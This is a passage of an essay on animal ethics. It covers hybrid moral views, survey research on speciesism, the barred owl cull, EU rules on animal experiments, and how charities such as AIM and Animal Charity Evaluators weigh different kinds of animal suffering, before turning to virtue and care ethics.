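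The capacity to suffer doesn't fully explain the difference either. Another 201 people read about either puppies who feel extremely strong pain or patients in a persistent vegetative state who feel nothing. Those who read about the puppies found the thought of harming them more unpleasant, yet judged it more acceptable to kill ten to save a hundred (3.80 against 3.10, d = 0.38). Closeness also made little difference. In a study of 301 people, those who imagined their own dogs or brothers gave much the same ratings as those who imagined unfamiliar dogs or strangers.

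The researchers infer that part of the difference comes from speciesism, defined here as valuing individuals less just because of their species. That is plausible, but some participants may have been considering the patients' families, or how frightening hospitals would be if doctors could kill patients for research.

Killoren and Streiffer similarly argue that someone who thinks like a utilitarian might still demand a wide margin before killing ten pigs, for example because she doubts that the vaccine will work. They also object that a hybrid view implies only that the killing is right on balance, not that it is "absolutely morally right". Ratings of objects support this objection. In a study of 557 people that compared humans, animals and objects, destroying ten chairs or paintings to save a hundred scored only 5.83 on average. Caviola and colleagues suggest that some people may believe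 in very weak constraints even for objects, but it seems at least as likely that many people avoid choosing the end of a scale.

People also differ a lot. Some would never kill ten of any species, while others would trade animals but never humans, or would trade either for a large enough number. The wording matters too. The share who would never kill ten humans to save other humans was 65% in the vaccine study but 46.5% when 142 people answered a bare question with no story. (Killoren and Streiffer give the second figure as 83.8%, but that was for killing humans to save pigs.)

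Even a unanimous survey wouldn't settle what is right. Kahane and Caviola think the studies remove the hybrid view's main support, its apparent obviousness. But they are also suspicious of the intuition that humans matter vastly more, partly because people with stronger speciesist attitudes tend to score higher on racism (r = 0.32) and sexism (r = 0.41). Children seem to have the intuition less strongly. In a study by Wilks and colleagues, 61% of adults would save one person over 100 dogs, while 71% of children aged six to ten would save the dogs. These findings don't prove that adults are wrong, and Kahane and Caviola conclude only that without these biases the gap between humans and animals would be considerably smaller.

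### Autonomy and deep commitments

A defender of the hybrid view can look for a difference between humans and animals that explains why constraints protect only humans, rather than rely on reactions to cases. Kagan discusses autonomy, the ability to form preferences about how one's life should go and to act on them. He thinks animals have less of it because their preferences concern fewer things and don't reach far into the future. Killoren and Streiffer reply that a healthy woman would then become far less autonomous as she aged, simply because she had fewer years left to plan, and that a monk with few wishes would be less autonomous than an art lover with opinions about everything. Kagan's own objection to the hybrid view is that autonomy comes in degrees, so it seems to support weaker constraints for animals rather than none.

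Killoren and Streiffer therefore try an argument that works even if pigs are as autonomous as people. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Something is good in itself for an individual only if that individual is able to value it.
2. Animals can't value their own autonomy, perhaps because they would need language to think about it.
3. If an animal's autonomy isn't good in itself for the animal, it has no moral value in itself.
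4. Human autonomy does have such value, and it is irreplaceable, so saving five people's autonomy doesn't make it acceptable to destroy one person's.
5. The things that do have value in an animal's life, such as food, play and company, are replaceable.

Killing one pig to save five would then replace some value with more of the same kind, while killing one person to save five would destroy something irreplaceable. Every premise is open to dispute. Health seems good for a plant even though plants can't value anything. Friendship seems irreplaceable, and pigs may have friends. The argument also awkwardly implies that newborn babies are replaceable, since they can't value their autonomy any more than pigs can.

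They also propose that some individuals have a capacity for "deep commitments" and others don't. A defender of this proposal would have to show that the capacity divides humans from animals, and explain why it gives someone a right against being sacrificed, not just more to lose.

### One theory for humans and animals

Tom Regan rejected the division. He argued that any individual with beliefs, desires and a welfare has a right to respectful treatment, and that using it as a mere resource for others violates that right. So he would have opposed infecting ten healthy pigs to save a hundred, just as he opposed experimenting on one dog to save people. But he was confident only that normal mammals aged one or over have this right. As Killoren and Streiffer point out, he allowed that utilitarianism might be appropriate for simpler sentient animals, which would be a hybrid view with the line in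 a different place.

Sebo (2022), in *Kantianism for humans, utilitarianism for nonhumans?*, objects that a hybrid view has no common measure for conflicts between its two halves. He thinks it couldn't determine which to choose if we had to kill either one person or 10,000 dogs. But a hybrid view with an absolute ban on killing people would require us to kill the dogs, even if there were ten billion of them.

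Sebo proposes a single criterion of rightness for all sentient beings, with different decision procedures for different groups. A utilitarian could accept this because people calculate consequences badly and in their own favour, so they usually do more good by following rules against harming. Someone who believes in rights could also accept it if rights have thresholds that permit, for example, harming one individual to save a million. Governments often make decisions on that scale, so they would have to weigh harms fairly often.

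How much weighing is appropriate depends on the animals. Humans have a strong interest in running their own lives, and institutions can treat them as individuals. Ants probably have much weaker interests, and there are too many of them to consider one by one, so decisions about ants should focus on their total welfare. Decisions about mice should fall somewhere between these two approaches. Someone who lives with a mouse should give it more individual protection than a government can give to every mouse in a city.

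This doesn't justify most of what people now do to animals. Sebo notes that even if we may save one person instead of a million mice, it doesn't follow that we may kill a million mice to save one person. He concludes that the current killing of animals for food and research is wrong.

His proposal doesn't cover everyone who believes in rights, since Regan accepted no such threshold. It may also permit too much weighing for captive animals. If bias is a reason to follow rules instead of calculating, it is a stronger one when people profit from the harm. Farmers and scientists can also protect captive animals individually, which nobody can do for ants.

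### Shooting owls to save owls

Latombe, Arbieu and colleagues, in *Clarifying ethical stances in conservation*, adapt the trolley problem for wildlife managers. In their basic case, a lake is drying out and its beavers will die. Diverting a river would save them but kill the beavers who live along it. They then vary the number and species of animals, how badly each animal is hurt, how far away and how certain the harm is, and who causes it. In one version, an invasive animal's weight sets the trolley rolling towards native animals. A manager can press a button that kills the invader and stops the trolley, or pull a lever that sends the trolley down a track where the invader will die. The lever represents managing the environment in a way that happens to be bad for the invader.

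The button resembles a plan that the US Fish and Wildlife Service adopted in August 2024. Barred owls come from eastern North America and spread during the twentieth century to the Pacific coast, where they drive out the smaller northern spotted owl. The plan allows trained shooters to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years in Washington, Oregon and California. A field experiment by David Wiens and colleagues (2021) provides good evidence that this helps. Spotted owls declined by about 12% a year where barred owls remained, but by only 0.2% where the researchers removed them. In October 2025, the US Senate voted 72 to 25 against cancelling the plan. How many owls are killed will depend on funding and on which agencies and landowners take part.

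The decision differs from a trolley case in several ways:

- The barred owls are themselves the threat, though they have done nothing wrong, whereas the man on the side track is a bystander.
- Nobody can settle the matter with one pull of a lever. Shooters have to keep going for decades, because new barred owls move in.
- There are more than two options. Managers could shoot owls in fewer places, protect more old forest, or do both.
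- The results are uncertain, especially over 30 years, and some owls may be wounded instead of dying at once.
- People share responsibility for the danger. They cut down much of the spotted owls' forest and probably helped barred owls spread west by changing the landscape.
- The plan is meant to save a kind of owl, and many of the spotted owls it would help haven't hatched yet.

Latombe and colleagues acknowledge several such limits. The trolley problem is an emergency with mutually exclusive options, while conservation often involves prevention, long-term planning and combinations of measures. They also find it less natural to imagine a species on the tracks than an individual, and even harder to compare the two.

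That comparison is central to the owl plan. Suppose that shooting all 450,000 barred owls saved 4,500 spotted owls, to use an invented figure. If only the owls' deaths mattered, a spotted owl's life would have to be worth at least 100 barred owls' lives to justify the plan. Nothing about what the two birds can feel suggests such a difference. So the plan would be wrong even on Nozick's hybrid view, which has no constraints against harming animals, unless it had large benefits elsewhere, for example to the barred owls' prey.

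Supporters can reply that the survival of a species has value apart from the welfare of its members, a view that Latombe and colleagues call ecocentrism. Regan disagreed because he thought only individuals have rights, and that rare animals have no stronger rights than common ones. So people who agree about how to compare and add up the owls' lives could still disagree about the plan.

### Weighing and limits in animal experiments

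Medical research raises the question of constraints more directly, because scientists breed healthy animals to harm them. Caviola and colleagues told 200 people at the University of Oxford about a planned programme of painful experiments on 50 young pigs, which would help thousands of sick pigs, or on 50 human infants, which would help thousands of infants. The participants didn't know the programme was fictional. They considered the research on pigs more justified than the research on infants (5.39 against 4.34 out of 7, d = 0.67). When they could help a group campaigning against the research, 38% wrote arguments on behalf of the infants and 19% on behalf of the pigs. They also gave an average of 52p of their £3 payment to oppose the research on infants and 21p to oppose that on pigs.

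The law makes a similar distinction but still gives animals some protection. In the European Union, Directive 2010/63/EU covers experiments on live vertebrates and on cephalopods such as octopuses. Before approving a project, the authorities must carry out a harm-benefit assessment to decide whether the expected benefits to people, animals or the environment justify the animals' suffering. The Directive doesn't specify how much benefit justifies a given amount of suffering, so the assessors have to use their judgement.

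Article 15(2) adds a limit by prohibiting any procedure that causes severe pain, suffering or distress that is likely to be long-lasting and cannot be relieved. Severe pain is still legal if it is brief or treatable. But under Article 55(3), a member state can provisionally allow a prohibited procedure for exceptional and scientifically justifiable reasons. It must inform the European Commission, which either authorises the measure for a fixed period or makes the state withdraw it.

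Two experiments might produce equally valuable results, one by giving 1,000 mice mild pain for a day and the other by putting a single mouse in untreatable agony for three weeks. Someone who added up the harm might prefer the second if she thought the agony was less than about 48 times as bad as the mild pain. The limit in Article 15(2) rules out the second experiment whatever the total harm, unless the exception applies.

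The law therefore combines weighing with a limit, but the limit is much weaker than the one that protects humans. Researchers may injure and kill mice to help thousands, as long as the suffering stays below a certain level, but they may not injure a person without consent for the same purpose, even if the injury is moderate. This limit is closer to the weak constraints that Caviola and colleagues describe than to Nozick's slogan or Regan's theory.

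Below that level, the law leaves a hard trade-off open. Article 13(2) tells researchers to prefer procedures that use the fewest animals and also those that cause the least pain, but these can conflict. Suppose scientists are testing a painkiller on two groups of injured rats, one of which gets the drug. A standard rule of thumb for the number of animals in each group is

n ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

where δ is the difference the scientists expect between the groups and σ is how much individual rats vary. If δ equals σ, they need 16 rats per group, or 32 in all. A milder injury might leave the drug less pain to relieve. If that halved δ, they would need 64 per group, or 128 in all. The milder experiment would cause less total harm only if the milder injury was less than a quarter as bad for each rat. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off animal would choose it even if the injury was half as bad.

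Using the same animal twice raises a similar problem, because it reduces the number of animals used but makes one of them suffer more. Article 16 allows reuse only if the earlier procedures were mild or moderate, the animal has fully recovered and the next procedure won't be severe. A vet must also take into account everything the animal has been through. Scientists who can't meet these conditions have to use another animal, even though this increases the number they harm.

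## Dividing a limited budget among animals

A charity that spends its money on hens doesn't harm the shrimps it could have helped instead, so a funder can seldom use constraints against harming to decide what to pay for, but still has to leave most animals out. Animal Ask, a group that researches possible campaigns, gives the example of choosing between phasing out fast-growing chickens and switching to pesticides that kill insects less painfully. Neither campaign is better for every animal, and no rule determines which should come first.

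### What a grant implies

Suppose a funder has $1 million and two applicants who each need all of it. One wants to reduce crowding in chicken sheds and the other wants to improve slaughter methods. If she funds the first, she acts as if preventing long, milder pain is worth at least as much as preventing short, severe pain, even if she never compared them. If she tosses a coin instead, she treats the two as equal. Rethink Priorities (2024) concludes more generally that anyone who wants to do the most good per dollar has to measure outcomes on a common scale, even when they affect different species.

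A single grant shows at most a limit on how a funder weighs one intensity of pain against another. Suppose the same money would prevent either 1,000 hours of disabling pain or one hour of excruciating pain. If she chooses the first, we can infer only that she considers an hour of excruciating pain no more than 1,000 times as bad as an hour of disabling pain. She could consider it twice as bad or 900 times as bad. Even the limit of 1,000 assumes that she chose by the amount of pain prevented, when she may have chosen the team she trusted more.

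The argument is stronger for someone who makes many grants. A foundation might have two teams that both work on chickens, each with $10,000 left to spend.

| Team | Excruciating pain it could prevent | Disabling pain it could prevent instead | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Slaughter team | 1 hour | 1,000 hours | Excruciating |
| Farm team | 1 hour | 50 hours | Disabling |

Together they prevent one hour of excruciating pain and 50 hours of disabling pain. If each had made the opposite choice, they would have prevented the same hour of excruciating pain and 1,000 hours of disabling pain, which is better at any exchange rate between the two. The foundation wasted money because one team acted as if excruciating pain was at least 1,000 times as bad as disabling pain and the other as if it was at most 50 times as bad. If both teams had used the same rate, whatever it was, they would have avoided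 this.

So a large funder has a good reason to write its rates down and apply them consistently. But a foundation that consistently used a rate of 5 when the correct rate was 5,000 could do more damage than an inconsistent one. The example also assumes that an hour of one chicken's pain can stand in for an hour of another's, which people who refuse to add up harms across individuals would deny.

### The suffering-adjusted day

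The charity incubator AIM has written its rates down. AIM's *SADs (Suffering-Adjusted Days)* (2024) gives this formula for its main estimate:

SADs = S × WR × WF × MW

S is the probability that the animal is sentient, and WR is its welfare range as a fraction of a human's. WF is the time an average animal spends at each of the four pain levels, and MW is the weight of each level compared with disabling pain. AIM calls MW "moral weight", although it compares levels of pain and not species. To combine WF and MW, one multiplies the time at each level by that level's weight and adds the results.

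Suppose that a $1,000 campaign moves 10,000 hens to better housing, which spares each hen 100 hours of hurtful pain, 24 hours of disabling pain and one minute of excruciating pain. Suppose also that hens have a 90% chance of being sentient and a welfare range of 0.4 if they are. All these inputs are invented, but the weights are AIM's from 2026: 0.244 for hurtful pain, 1 for disabling pain and 11.7 for excruciating pain. Each hen is then spared

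100 × 0.244 + 24 × 1 + (1/60) × 11.7 ≈ 48.6 hours

of pain, expressed as disabling pain, or about 2.02 days. Multiplying by 0.9 and 0.4 gives 0.73 SADs per hen, and so about 7.3 SADs per dollar. The minute of excruciating pain contributes only 0.2 of the 48.6 hours. If excruciating pain had a weight of 1,500, that minute would count for 25 hours, slightly more than the whole day of disabling pain.

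The welfare range in this formula has to be the range the animal would have if it were sentient. Many published figures already account for the chance that it isn't sentient, so multiplying them by S would count that chance twice. AIM gave some credence to the view that one shouldn't apply the two adjustments together.

AIM also makes a second estimate, to which it gives less weight, by assuming that welfare tracks mortality. It scales the pain in an animal's usual conditions in proportion to the death rate. Suppose a caged hen has the equivalent of 20 days of disabling pain, and better housing cuts deaths from 10% to 8%. Her estimated pain then falls to 16 days, a reduction of four days rather than the main estimate's two. If the main estimate gets 80% of the weight, the combined reduction is 2.4 days.

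Deaths are easier to count than hours of pain, but counting them can give misleading results. More hens may die in an aviary than in a battery cage when the owner is new to aviaries, so an estimate based on deaths could rank the aviary lower even if its hens spend far less time in pain. It would also leave out the benefits of better stunning, which doesn't change how many birds die on the farm.

### A ranking that reverses

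The SAD is meant for comparing projects, and the comparison can depend entirely on the pain weights. Take two hypothetical projects that help the same species. Per dollar, project A prevents 400 hours of hurtful pain, while project B prevents two hours of disabling pain and half an hour of excruciating pain. In hours of disabling pain, AIM's weights give

A: 400 × 0.244 = 97.6

B: 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 11.7 = 7.85

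A looks about 12 times as good as B. But if we keep the other weights and let E be the weight of excruciating pain, B is better when 2 + 0.5E > 97.6, or when E is above about 191.

AIM's weights have been on both sides of that threshold. In 2025, it treated excruciating pain as about 1,000 times as bad as hurtful pain. At that ratio, half an hour of excruciating pain is as bad as 500 hours of hurtful pain, so B would rank higher even without counting its two hours of disabling pain. The 2026 revision lowered the ratio to 48, which would have reversed the ranking even though nothing had changed for the animals.

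Adding a second species makes the result even less stable. Suppose A helps shrimps and B helps chickens. By Rethink Priorities' 2023 median estimates, an hour of a shrimp's pain counts for about a tenth as much as an hour of a chicken's, so A's lead shrinks to roughly 9 against 7.85. B is far ahead on estimates that give more weight to neuron counts.

### AIM's change in 2026

Since April 2026, AIM has prioritized its disaggregated results over single scores like these. It doubted its pain weights and found the uncertainty about them technically complex to model, according to a passage Vasco Grilo quoted in the discussion of Fairless and colleagues' June update. It still calculates a single score, but calls this "a legacy approach that we keep for information only".

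Grilo worried that unstated trade-offs would be harder to examine and, on 8 June, proposed that AIM publish six figures for each project. Four would give the days of pain prevented per dollar, one for each level of pain. The fifth would convert these into days of disabling pain, and the sixth would adjust for species. Readers who disagreed with a weight could then replace it with their own.

The sixth figure is there because separating the pain levels doesn't remove the comparison between species, which Grilo considered even less certain. With exponents from 0 to 1 in his neuron formula, an hour of a shrimp's disabling pain could be anything from a millionth as intense as a human's to equally intense. (He gives the lower end as a trillionth, but that would need an exponent of 2.)

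Morgan Fairless replied the next day. He thought the separate figures were good enough for reasonable guesses. He doubted that anyone would ever gain much clarity about the weights, because people also reasonably disagree about sentience and welfare ranges. Grilo answered on 10 June that the weights do affect his priorities. If the worst pains turned out to be much worse than the others, he would give more priority to brief but very painful harms, particularly those just before slaughter.

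Fairless's view works well when projects prevent the same kinds of pain, but it doesn't help with choosing between projects A and B. One prevents 400 hours of hurtful pain, and the other prevents two hours of disabling pain and half an hour of excruciating pain. Anyone who chooses between them has to weight these kinds of pain, if only in her head. Publishing only the scores, 97.6 and 7.85, is worse in another way, because readers can't see that the ranking depends on a number nobody has measured. Publishing both the separate figures and the scores, as Grilo suggests, seems better than publishing either alone, though many readers will probably remember only the scores.

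People also disagree about which kind of result is easier to understand. The Welfare Footprint Institute says that anybody can grasp ten minutes of excruciating pain, whereas a converted total has no intuitive meaning. A commenter on *Short agony or long ache*, a forum post about comparing brief and lasting suffering, found separate figures for each kind of pain more confusing. The commenter thought that someone who reads that a reform for chickens increases annoying pain by 4.5% and reduces the worse kinds may wonder whether it is good at all, and that people cite such research less as a result.

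### How Animal Charity Evaluators chooses

Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) recommends charities to donors, so it has to do the ranking itself. Its *Evaluation Criteria* explains how it judged charities in 2025. ACE adapted AIM's SADs and divided the suffering each programme prevented by its cost, including a share of overheads. To do this, staff estimated how many animals a programme affected, what would have happened without it, and how much of the credit belonged to other groups. They often gave optimistic, conservative and best-guess figures.

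When a result might be wrong by orders of magnitude, Animal Charity Evaluators, instead of estimating SADs, uses an intermediate measure such as the number of animals spared, people reached or research papers published. It admits that these measures are much less useful for comparing charities. They also assign relative values implicitly. Ranking charities by animals spared, for example, counts a shrimp the same as a cow and a day of relief the same as a year.

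The choice of measure matters in practice. *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland* estimates that five programmes run by one charity together help about 136 animals per dollar, or 32 years of farmed animal life, which is less than three months for each animal. The programmes include work to improve conditions for hens and broilers, ban fur farming and block new factory farms. All five are within a factor of ten of one another in animal-years per dollar. The disputed pain weights differ by far more than that, so they could easily change the programmes' ranking.

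Besides the calculation, evaluators consider how convincing a charity's plan is, rating it from "not convinced" to "fully convinced", and how sure they are of that rating. They also ask what the charity would do with more money, because a programme with an excellent record may have no good use for it.

In *Announcing the Charities Under Evaluation in 2026*, Mak (2026) describes a similar mixture in the latest round. Twenty-eight charities passed the first screening. Staff then assessed their plans, made rough cost-effectiveness estimates of their main programmes, and chose six for full evaluation, with decisions due on 10 November.

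### Animals in cost-benefit analysis

Governments compare policies using cost-benefit analysis, which usually leaves animals out. Officials put a monetary value on every gain and loss, as far as they can, and compare the totals. American agencies have had to do this for major regulations since 1981. Unless analysts include animal welfare directly, a hen's pain counts only if a person is willing to pay to prevent it. The philosopher Mark Budolfson and the economist Dean Spears called in 2020 for analysts to include it.

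Fischer explains that willingness to pay is a poor guide when a policy affects large numbers of animals. Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migratory waterfowl, and got very similar answers for 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds. A policy on broilers may affect tens of millions of birds, so a survey of this kind would hardly account for most of them.

Health economists avoid this problem by pricing one unit of health and multiplying. If a healthy year of life is worth $100,000, saving 1,000 such years is worth $100 million. For animals, Fischer imagines that improving a chicken's welfare by 10 points out of 100 for a year is worth $1. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a ban on cages raised the welfare of 10 million hens by 30 points each and added $50 million a year to the cost of eggs. The benefit would be worth $30 million a year, so the ban would fail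 a cost-benefit test. It would pass if 10 points were worth more than about $1.67.

This makes the result depend on the number of hens, but economists still set the price of a point by asking people or watching what they buy. If the public cares little about hens, that price will be low, so the method doesn't give hens equal consideration.

It also requires a ratio scale, and since most welfare scores are only ordinal, economists have begun to convert them. One of them, Espinosa, starts from the Five Freedoms, a standard list that includes freedom from hunger, pain and fear. Each freedom gets from 0 points for no violation to 4 for a very severe one, and

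welfare = 1 − (total points / 15)

A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below 0 means the animal would be better off dead. Fischer notes that the formula gives all five freedoms equal weight and counts a step from very severe to severe the same as a step from moderate to mild.

Under these assumptions, an animal in very severe pain whose other freedoms are intact scores 1 − 4/15, or 0.73. An animal with a mild violation of each freedom scores 1 − 5/15, or 0.67, and so counts as worse off. Few people who have thought about extreme pain would accept that ranking, however much weight they give such pain.

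Some welfare scientists may not want to help build such a scale, because they think a small cut and a botched slaughter can't be reduced to two numbers. Fischer replies that a tool for making decisions can leave out a lot and still be useful. Hospital staff sort emergency patients into red, yellow and green, which tells them whom to see first and ignores everything else. The comparison is limited, because nobody adds up the colours to decide whether ten yellow patients outweigh one red one, while a cost-benefit analysis does add up its numbers. Fischer's more persuasive reply is that governments are going to use cost-benefit analysis anyway, so if welfare scientists stay away, economists will choose the numbers without them.

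### False precision

The campaign for 10,000 hens scored 7.3 SADs per dollar, but the inputs are too uncertain to justify that precision. Suppose the number of hens, their welfare range, the hours of pain and the pain weights could each be three times too high or too low. If every error moved the score in the same direction, it would be wrong by a factor of 81. Independent errors partly cancel, so if the 90% range for each input runs from a third of its estimate to three times its estimate, the 90% range for the score runs from about 0.8 to 66.

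Comparisons between projects can be more reliable than the scores themselves. Two hen campaigns use the same estimate of hens' welfare range, so an error in it raises or lowers both scores equally. But the project with the highest of many rough scores is likely to be one whose score is too high. If 28 charities were equally good and their estimates were typically off by a random factor of two, the highest-scoring charity would appear about four times as good as it was. This is a reason to investigate the leading candidates further before funding them.

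Defenders reply that judgement without numbers is no more reliable. In an earlier account of its estimates, Animal Charity Evaluators argued that the evidence is equally weak for both kinds of assessment, and that people notice the uncertainty more when they see a figure. That seems right, although people can also repeat a figure without its original warnings.

A very rough estimate may be good enough for a modest purpose. Wild Animal Initiative's *A case study in cost-effectiveness* estimates the cost of sparing a raccoon from rabies by vaccination, with a stated uncertainty of about a factor of 100 in either direction. The estimate was meant to check whether research on wild animals could plausibly lead to very cost-effective ways of helping them, not to rank vaccination against other projects.

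### What is hard to measure

Many advocates want to end factory farming, not just improve it. *Animal advocates should be cautious of cost-effectiveness*, a forum post, argues that cost-effectiveness calculations serve these advocates badly. One project might lobby for meat substitutes, another build a network of activists and a third sue a large company. These projects aim at different intermediate results, so there is no shared unit for comparing them. Cost-effectiveness is also easiest to calculate for quick, measurable results, which are unlikely to always be the most important ones.

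The post accepts calculation when projects share a strategy, such as raising the market share of meat substitutes, or when one approach is obviously far better than another. Otherwise it recommends asking whether a project is strategic, needed, likely to succeed, and efficient compared with others with the same aim.

Animal Charity Evaluators concedes part of this, saying that many programmes suit its method badly because they aim at slow changes in attitudes or policy, and that it often has to leave such effects out. Faunalytics' *The Quiet Power Of Research*, written from the viewpoint of a charity evaluated in 2025, describes a similar problem with research. A count of published papers doesn't show whether any of them helped an animal. In 2026 Mak reported that Animal Charity Evaluators would not re-evaluate Good Food Fund, one of its recommended charities, partly because it now wanted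 more measurable changes from groups in unpredictable environments. That may be sensible caution, but it is also the kind of pressure the forum post warns about.

One commenter on the post replied that leaving out an effect because it is hard to measure amounts to estimating it at zero, and that zero is almost certainly wrong. The commenter thought the post's four questions should also be answered with numbers, including estimates of how large the success would be, how likely it is and what would happen anyway.

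We can apply this to a campaign that is unlikely to succeed. At the Polish programmes' rate, $1 million would affect 32 million years of animal life. Suppose the money could instead support a campaign to end an industry ten years early. If the industry has 200 million animals alive at any time, success would affect two billion animal-years. If both options did equal good per animal-year, the campaign would be the better use of the $1 million as long as the money raised its chance of success by more than 1.6 percentage points. If ending the industry did four times as much good per animal-year as reforming it, the threshold would fall to 0.4 points.

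This at least shows what an advocate of the campaign has to believe. But nobody has a record of abolished industries to judge whether $1 million buys 1.6 points or a thousandth of a point, and anyone's estimate will probably reflect how they already felt about the campaign. The commenter is right that zero is a bad estimate, but a made-up number won't necessarily lead to a better decision than the post's four questions.

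People also disagree about what to measure, and better estimates wouldn't resolve that. Another commenter on *Animal advocates should be cautious of cost-effectiveness* cared only about suffering and happiness, and thought that some farm animals, such as organically kept hens, may have lives worth living. On that view, measuring suffering prevented would favour reform in some cases where measuring progress towards ending farms would favour abolition, so choosing a measure already means taking a side.

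### Soil animals

Calculations can also go wrong by including too much. *Prioritising animal welfare over global health and development?* argues that charities that save human lives also change how many farmed animals people eat and how much forest they clear, and that these side effects could decide whether a charity does good or harm. Land use matters so much because a square metre of soil can easily contain a million nematodes, which are microscopic worms.

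Suppose that hens in an aviary eat slightly more than caged hens, so that each needs four more square metres of cropland, and that ploughing grassland removes half a million nematodes per square metre. Moving one hen to an aviary then means two million fewer nematodes. Suppose also that nematodes have a 1% chance of being sentient. These figures are all invented, apart from the size of a nematode population.

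The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, and a hen has about 220 million. If welfare ranges are proportional to neuron counts, the missing nematodes together count for about 0.03 of a hen, after allowing for the 1%. If we instead use Grilo's formula with an exponent of 0.188, the value that best matches the figures in Fischer's book, they count for about 1,600 hens, and the aviary's effect on the hen herself hardly matters by comparison.

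The decision would depend on whether a nematode's life is good or bad, which nobody knows. The extra ploughing is a large benefit that strengthens the case for the aviary if nematodes' lives are bad, but it makes the aviary a disaster if they are good. Grilo argued in a 2025 post that the effects on microorganisms are larger still.

One reply is to leave such creatures out because the models weren't made for them, as Fischer said when Grilo applied one of them to nematodes and bacteria. This is a reason to distrust the figure of 1,600, but it doesn't give us a better one. Another reply is that if a nematode's life is as likely to be good as bad, the expected effect of removing it is zero, so we can go back to considering the hen. But someone who thought the probability of a bad life was 51% instead of 50% would still have to count an expected effect equivalent to 32 hens.

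A funder could also ignore very small probabilities, but she would have to choose a cutoff, and 1% isn't usually small enough to ignore. Or she could hold that a nematode's loss is too slight to count against a hen's months of pain, however many nematodes there are. Lohmar's argument about bees makes this second view harder to defend, because if a nematode feels anything at all, its short life is everything it has.

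It is also reasonable to work backwards from the conclusion. Someone who is more confident that cages are bad for the world than she is of any estimate for worms can conclude that the chance of sentience, the exponent or the simple adding up must be wrong. Scientists do much the same when they adjust an instrument after an impossible reading. But this reasoning is risky, because people once found it just as absurd that the suffering of chickens or fish might outweigh human interests, and they could have used it to leave those animals out.

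## Acting well without calculation: virtue, care and settled rules

A shepherd who finds a ewe stuck on her back turns her over without comparing the ewe's welfare range with anyone else's. Stopping to compare would probably make the shepherd worse at the job. Several philosophers think that most good conduct towards animals is like this and depends more on character, attention or sound habits than on solving dilemmas. Their arguments differ in how much room they leave for weighing.

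### Pincoffs on quandaries

In *Quandary Ethics* (1971), Edmund Pincoffs complained that other philosophers treated ethics as a method for getting people out of difficult situations. He pointed out that this idea was recent, and that Plato, Aristotle, the Stoics and Hume had been at least as interested in what sort of person to be.

Pincoffs objected that philosophers describe a quandary as if anyone might be in it. The person beside the trolley switch has no past and no commitments, so the right answer has to be the same for everybody. Pincoffs thought what someone should do can depend on the standards she has set for herself. For example, a vet who has resolved never to kill a healthy animal for its owner's convenience has a reason to refuse that a colleague may lack, and she needn't think the colleague wicked.

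Concentrating on quandaries also leaves out how they arose. The firefighter who can open only one door is in a terrible position partly because somebody built a barn that burns easily and filled it with pigs. A more careful farmer might have prevented the situation.

But good character can't prevent every dilemma. Bird flu can reach a well-run farm, and a new manager may inherit a bad one. Prevention also costs money. Suppose a barn of 1,000 pigs has a 1 in 2,000 chance of burning down in any year, and the farmer can afford either sprinklers or softer flooring. The sprinklers would save an average of half a pig a year from a dreadful death, while the flooring would make every pig's feet a little less sore every day. A conscientious farmer would want both, so she can't choose between them just by being conscientious.

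### Fried on risk

The farmer's problem differs from a trolley case because nobody knows whether the barn will burn. This is why Fried thinks principles drawn from trolley cases don't help with everyday risks.

A strict duty not to harm gives absurd results when we apply it to risk. If workers collect 10,000 hens from a barn, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking each hen's bones, they will injure ten hens on average, and the chance that they injure none is about 1 in 22,000. A rule against injuring any hen to benefit others would therefore stop them from collecting the flock at all. If some risk is acceptable, we need to know how much, and Fried doesn't think anyone has found a workable answer that avoids adding up harms and benefits.

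Her argument is therefore a reason to stop relying on trolley cases but not to stop weighing, which people who cite her against trolley-style reasoning about animals can easily miss.

We can sometimes justify a risk to each animal separately because it improves that animal's prospects, as when we move hens to an aviary. This still involves comparing probabilities, but only within a single life. We can't justify the risk this way when workers collect hens for slaughter, because the hens get nothing in return.

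### Hursthouse on virtue

In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse proposes that an act is right if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. She rejects the idea that the balance of harms makes an act right. Her account provides rules of a kind, such as "do what is kind" and "don't do what is cruel", though applying them takes experience and judgement.

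In *Virtue Ethics and the Treatment of Animals* (2011), Hursthouse argues that we don't need to ask whether animals have moral status, the question that opens many books on animal ethics. The question sorts everything into things that matter and things that don't, but a decision about an animal may depend on whether it is a pet, a pest or a member of an endangered species, and on what someone proposes to do to it. She thinks a person who knows how factory farms treat animals and could easily eat something else can't call it compassionate to keep buying the meat because it tastes nice.

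One might object that this gets the explanation backwards, since kicking a dog seems wrong because of the dog's pain, not the kicker's flawed character. Hursthouse can reply that a kind person leaves the dog alone because kicking it would hurt it, not because she is thinking about her own kindness. A utilitarian will still ask why we need to mention the kind person at all if the pain is already a sufficient reason.

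Virtue ethics can guide some choices between strangers. If a vet has one dose of painkiller and two unfamiliar dogs in equal pain, she may treat either. Hursthouse accepts that some dilemmas have no single right answer, and that two virtuous people could choose differently and both act well. Hursthouse would expect the vet to regret leaving the other dog untreated, which a calculation of totals doesn't require.

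Choices between larger and more varied groups are harder. Suppose a donor's money could spare either ten cows a month of lameness each or a million fish six minutes of suffocation each. That is 7,200 cow hours against 100,000 fish hours, or about 14 fish hours for each cow hour. Compassion favours helping both groups. A defender of virtue could say that a wise donor would see what to do. But she would presumably want to know how many fish there are, how much they can feel and how bad suffocation is, and we might doubt her wisdom if she took no interest in the numbers. In considering these things she would be weighing, even if she used no formula and denied that the total makes her choice right.

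### Gruen and Crary on care

The American philosopher Lori Gruen starts from the relationships people already have with animals. In *Entangled Empathy* (2015), she describes a kind of attention that mixes feeling with thought. We try to work out what an animal's situation is like for it, using what we know about its species and history, and check that we aren't just imagining ourselves in its place. Then we ask how our actions have affected it and what it needs from us.

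This attention is useful whatever one thinks about aggregation. A lame hen may hide her pain, but someone who knows her is more likely to notice that she has stopped dustbathing. In *Inside Ethics* (2016), Alice Crary makes the stronger claim that some facts about animals, such as what they are expressing or suffering, are visible only to someone with the right moral sensitivity. If she is right, a neutral observer who collected data first and applied values afterwards would miss those facts.

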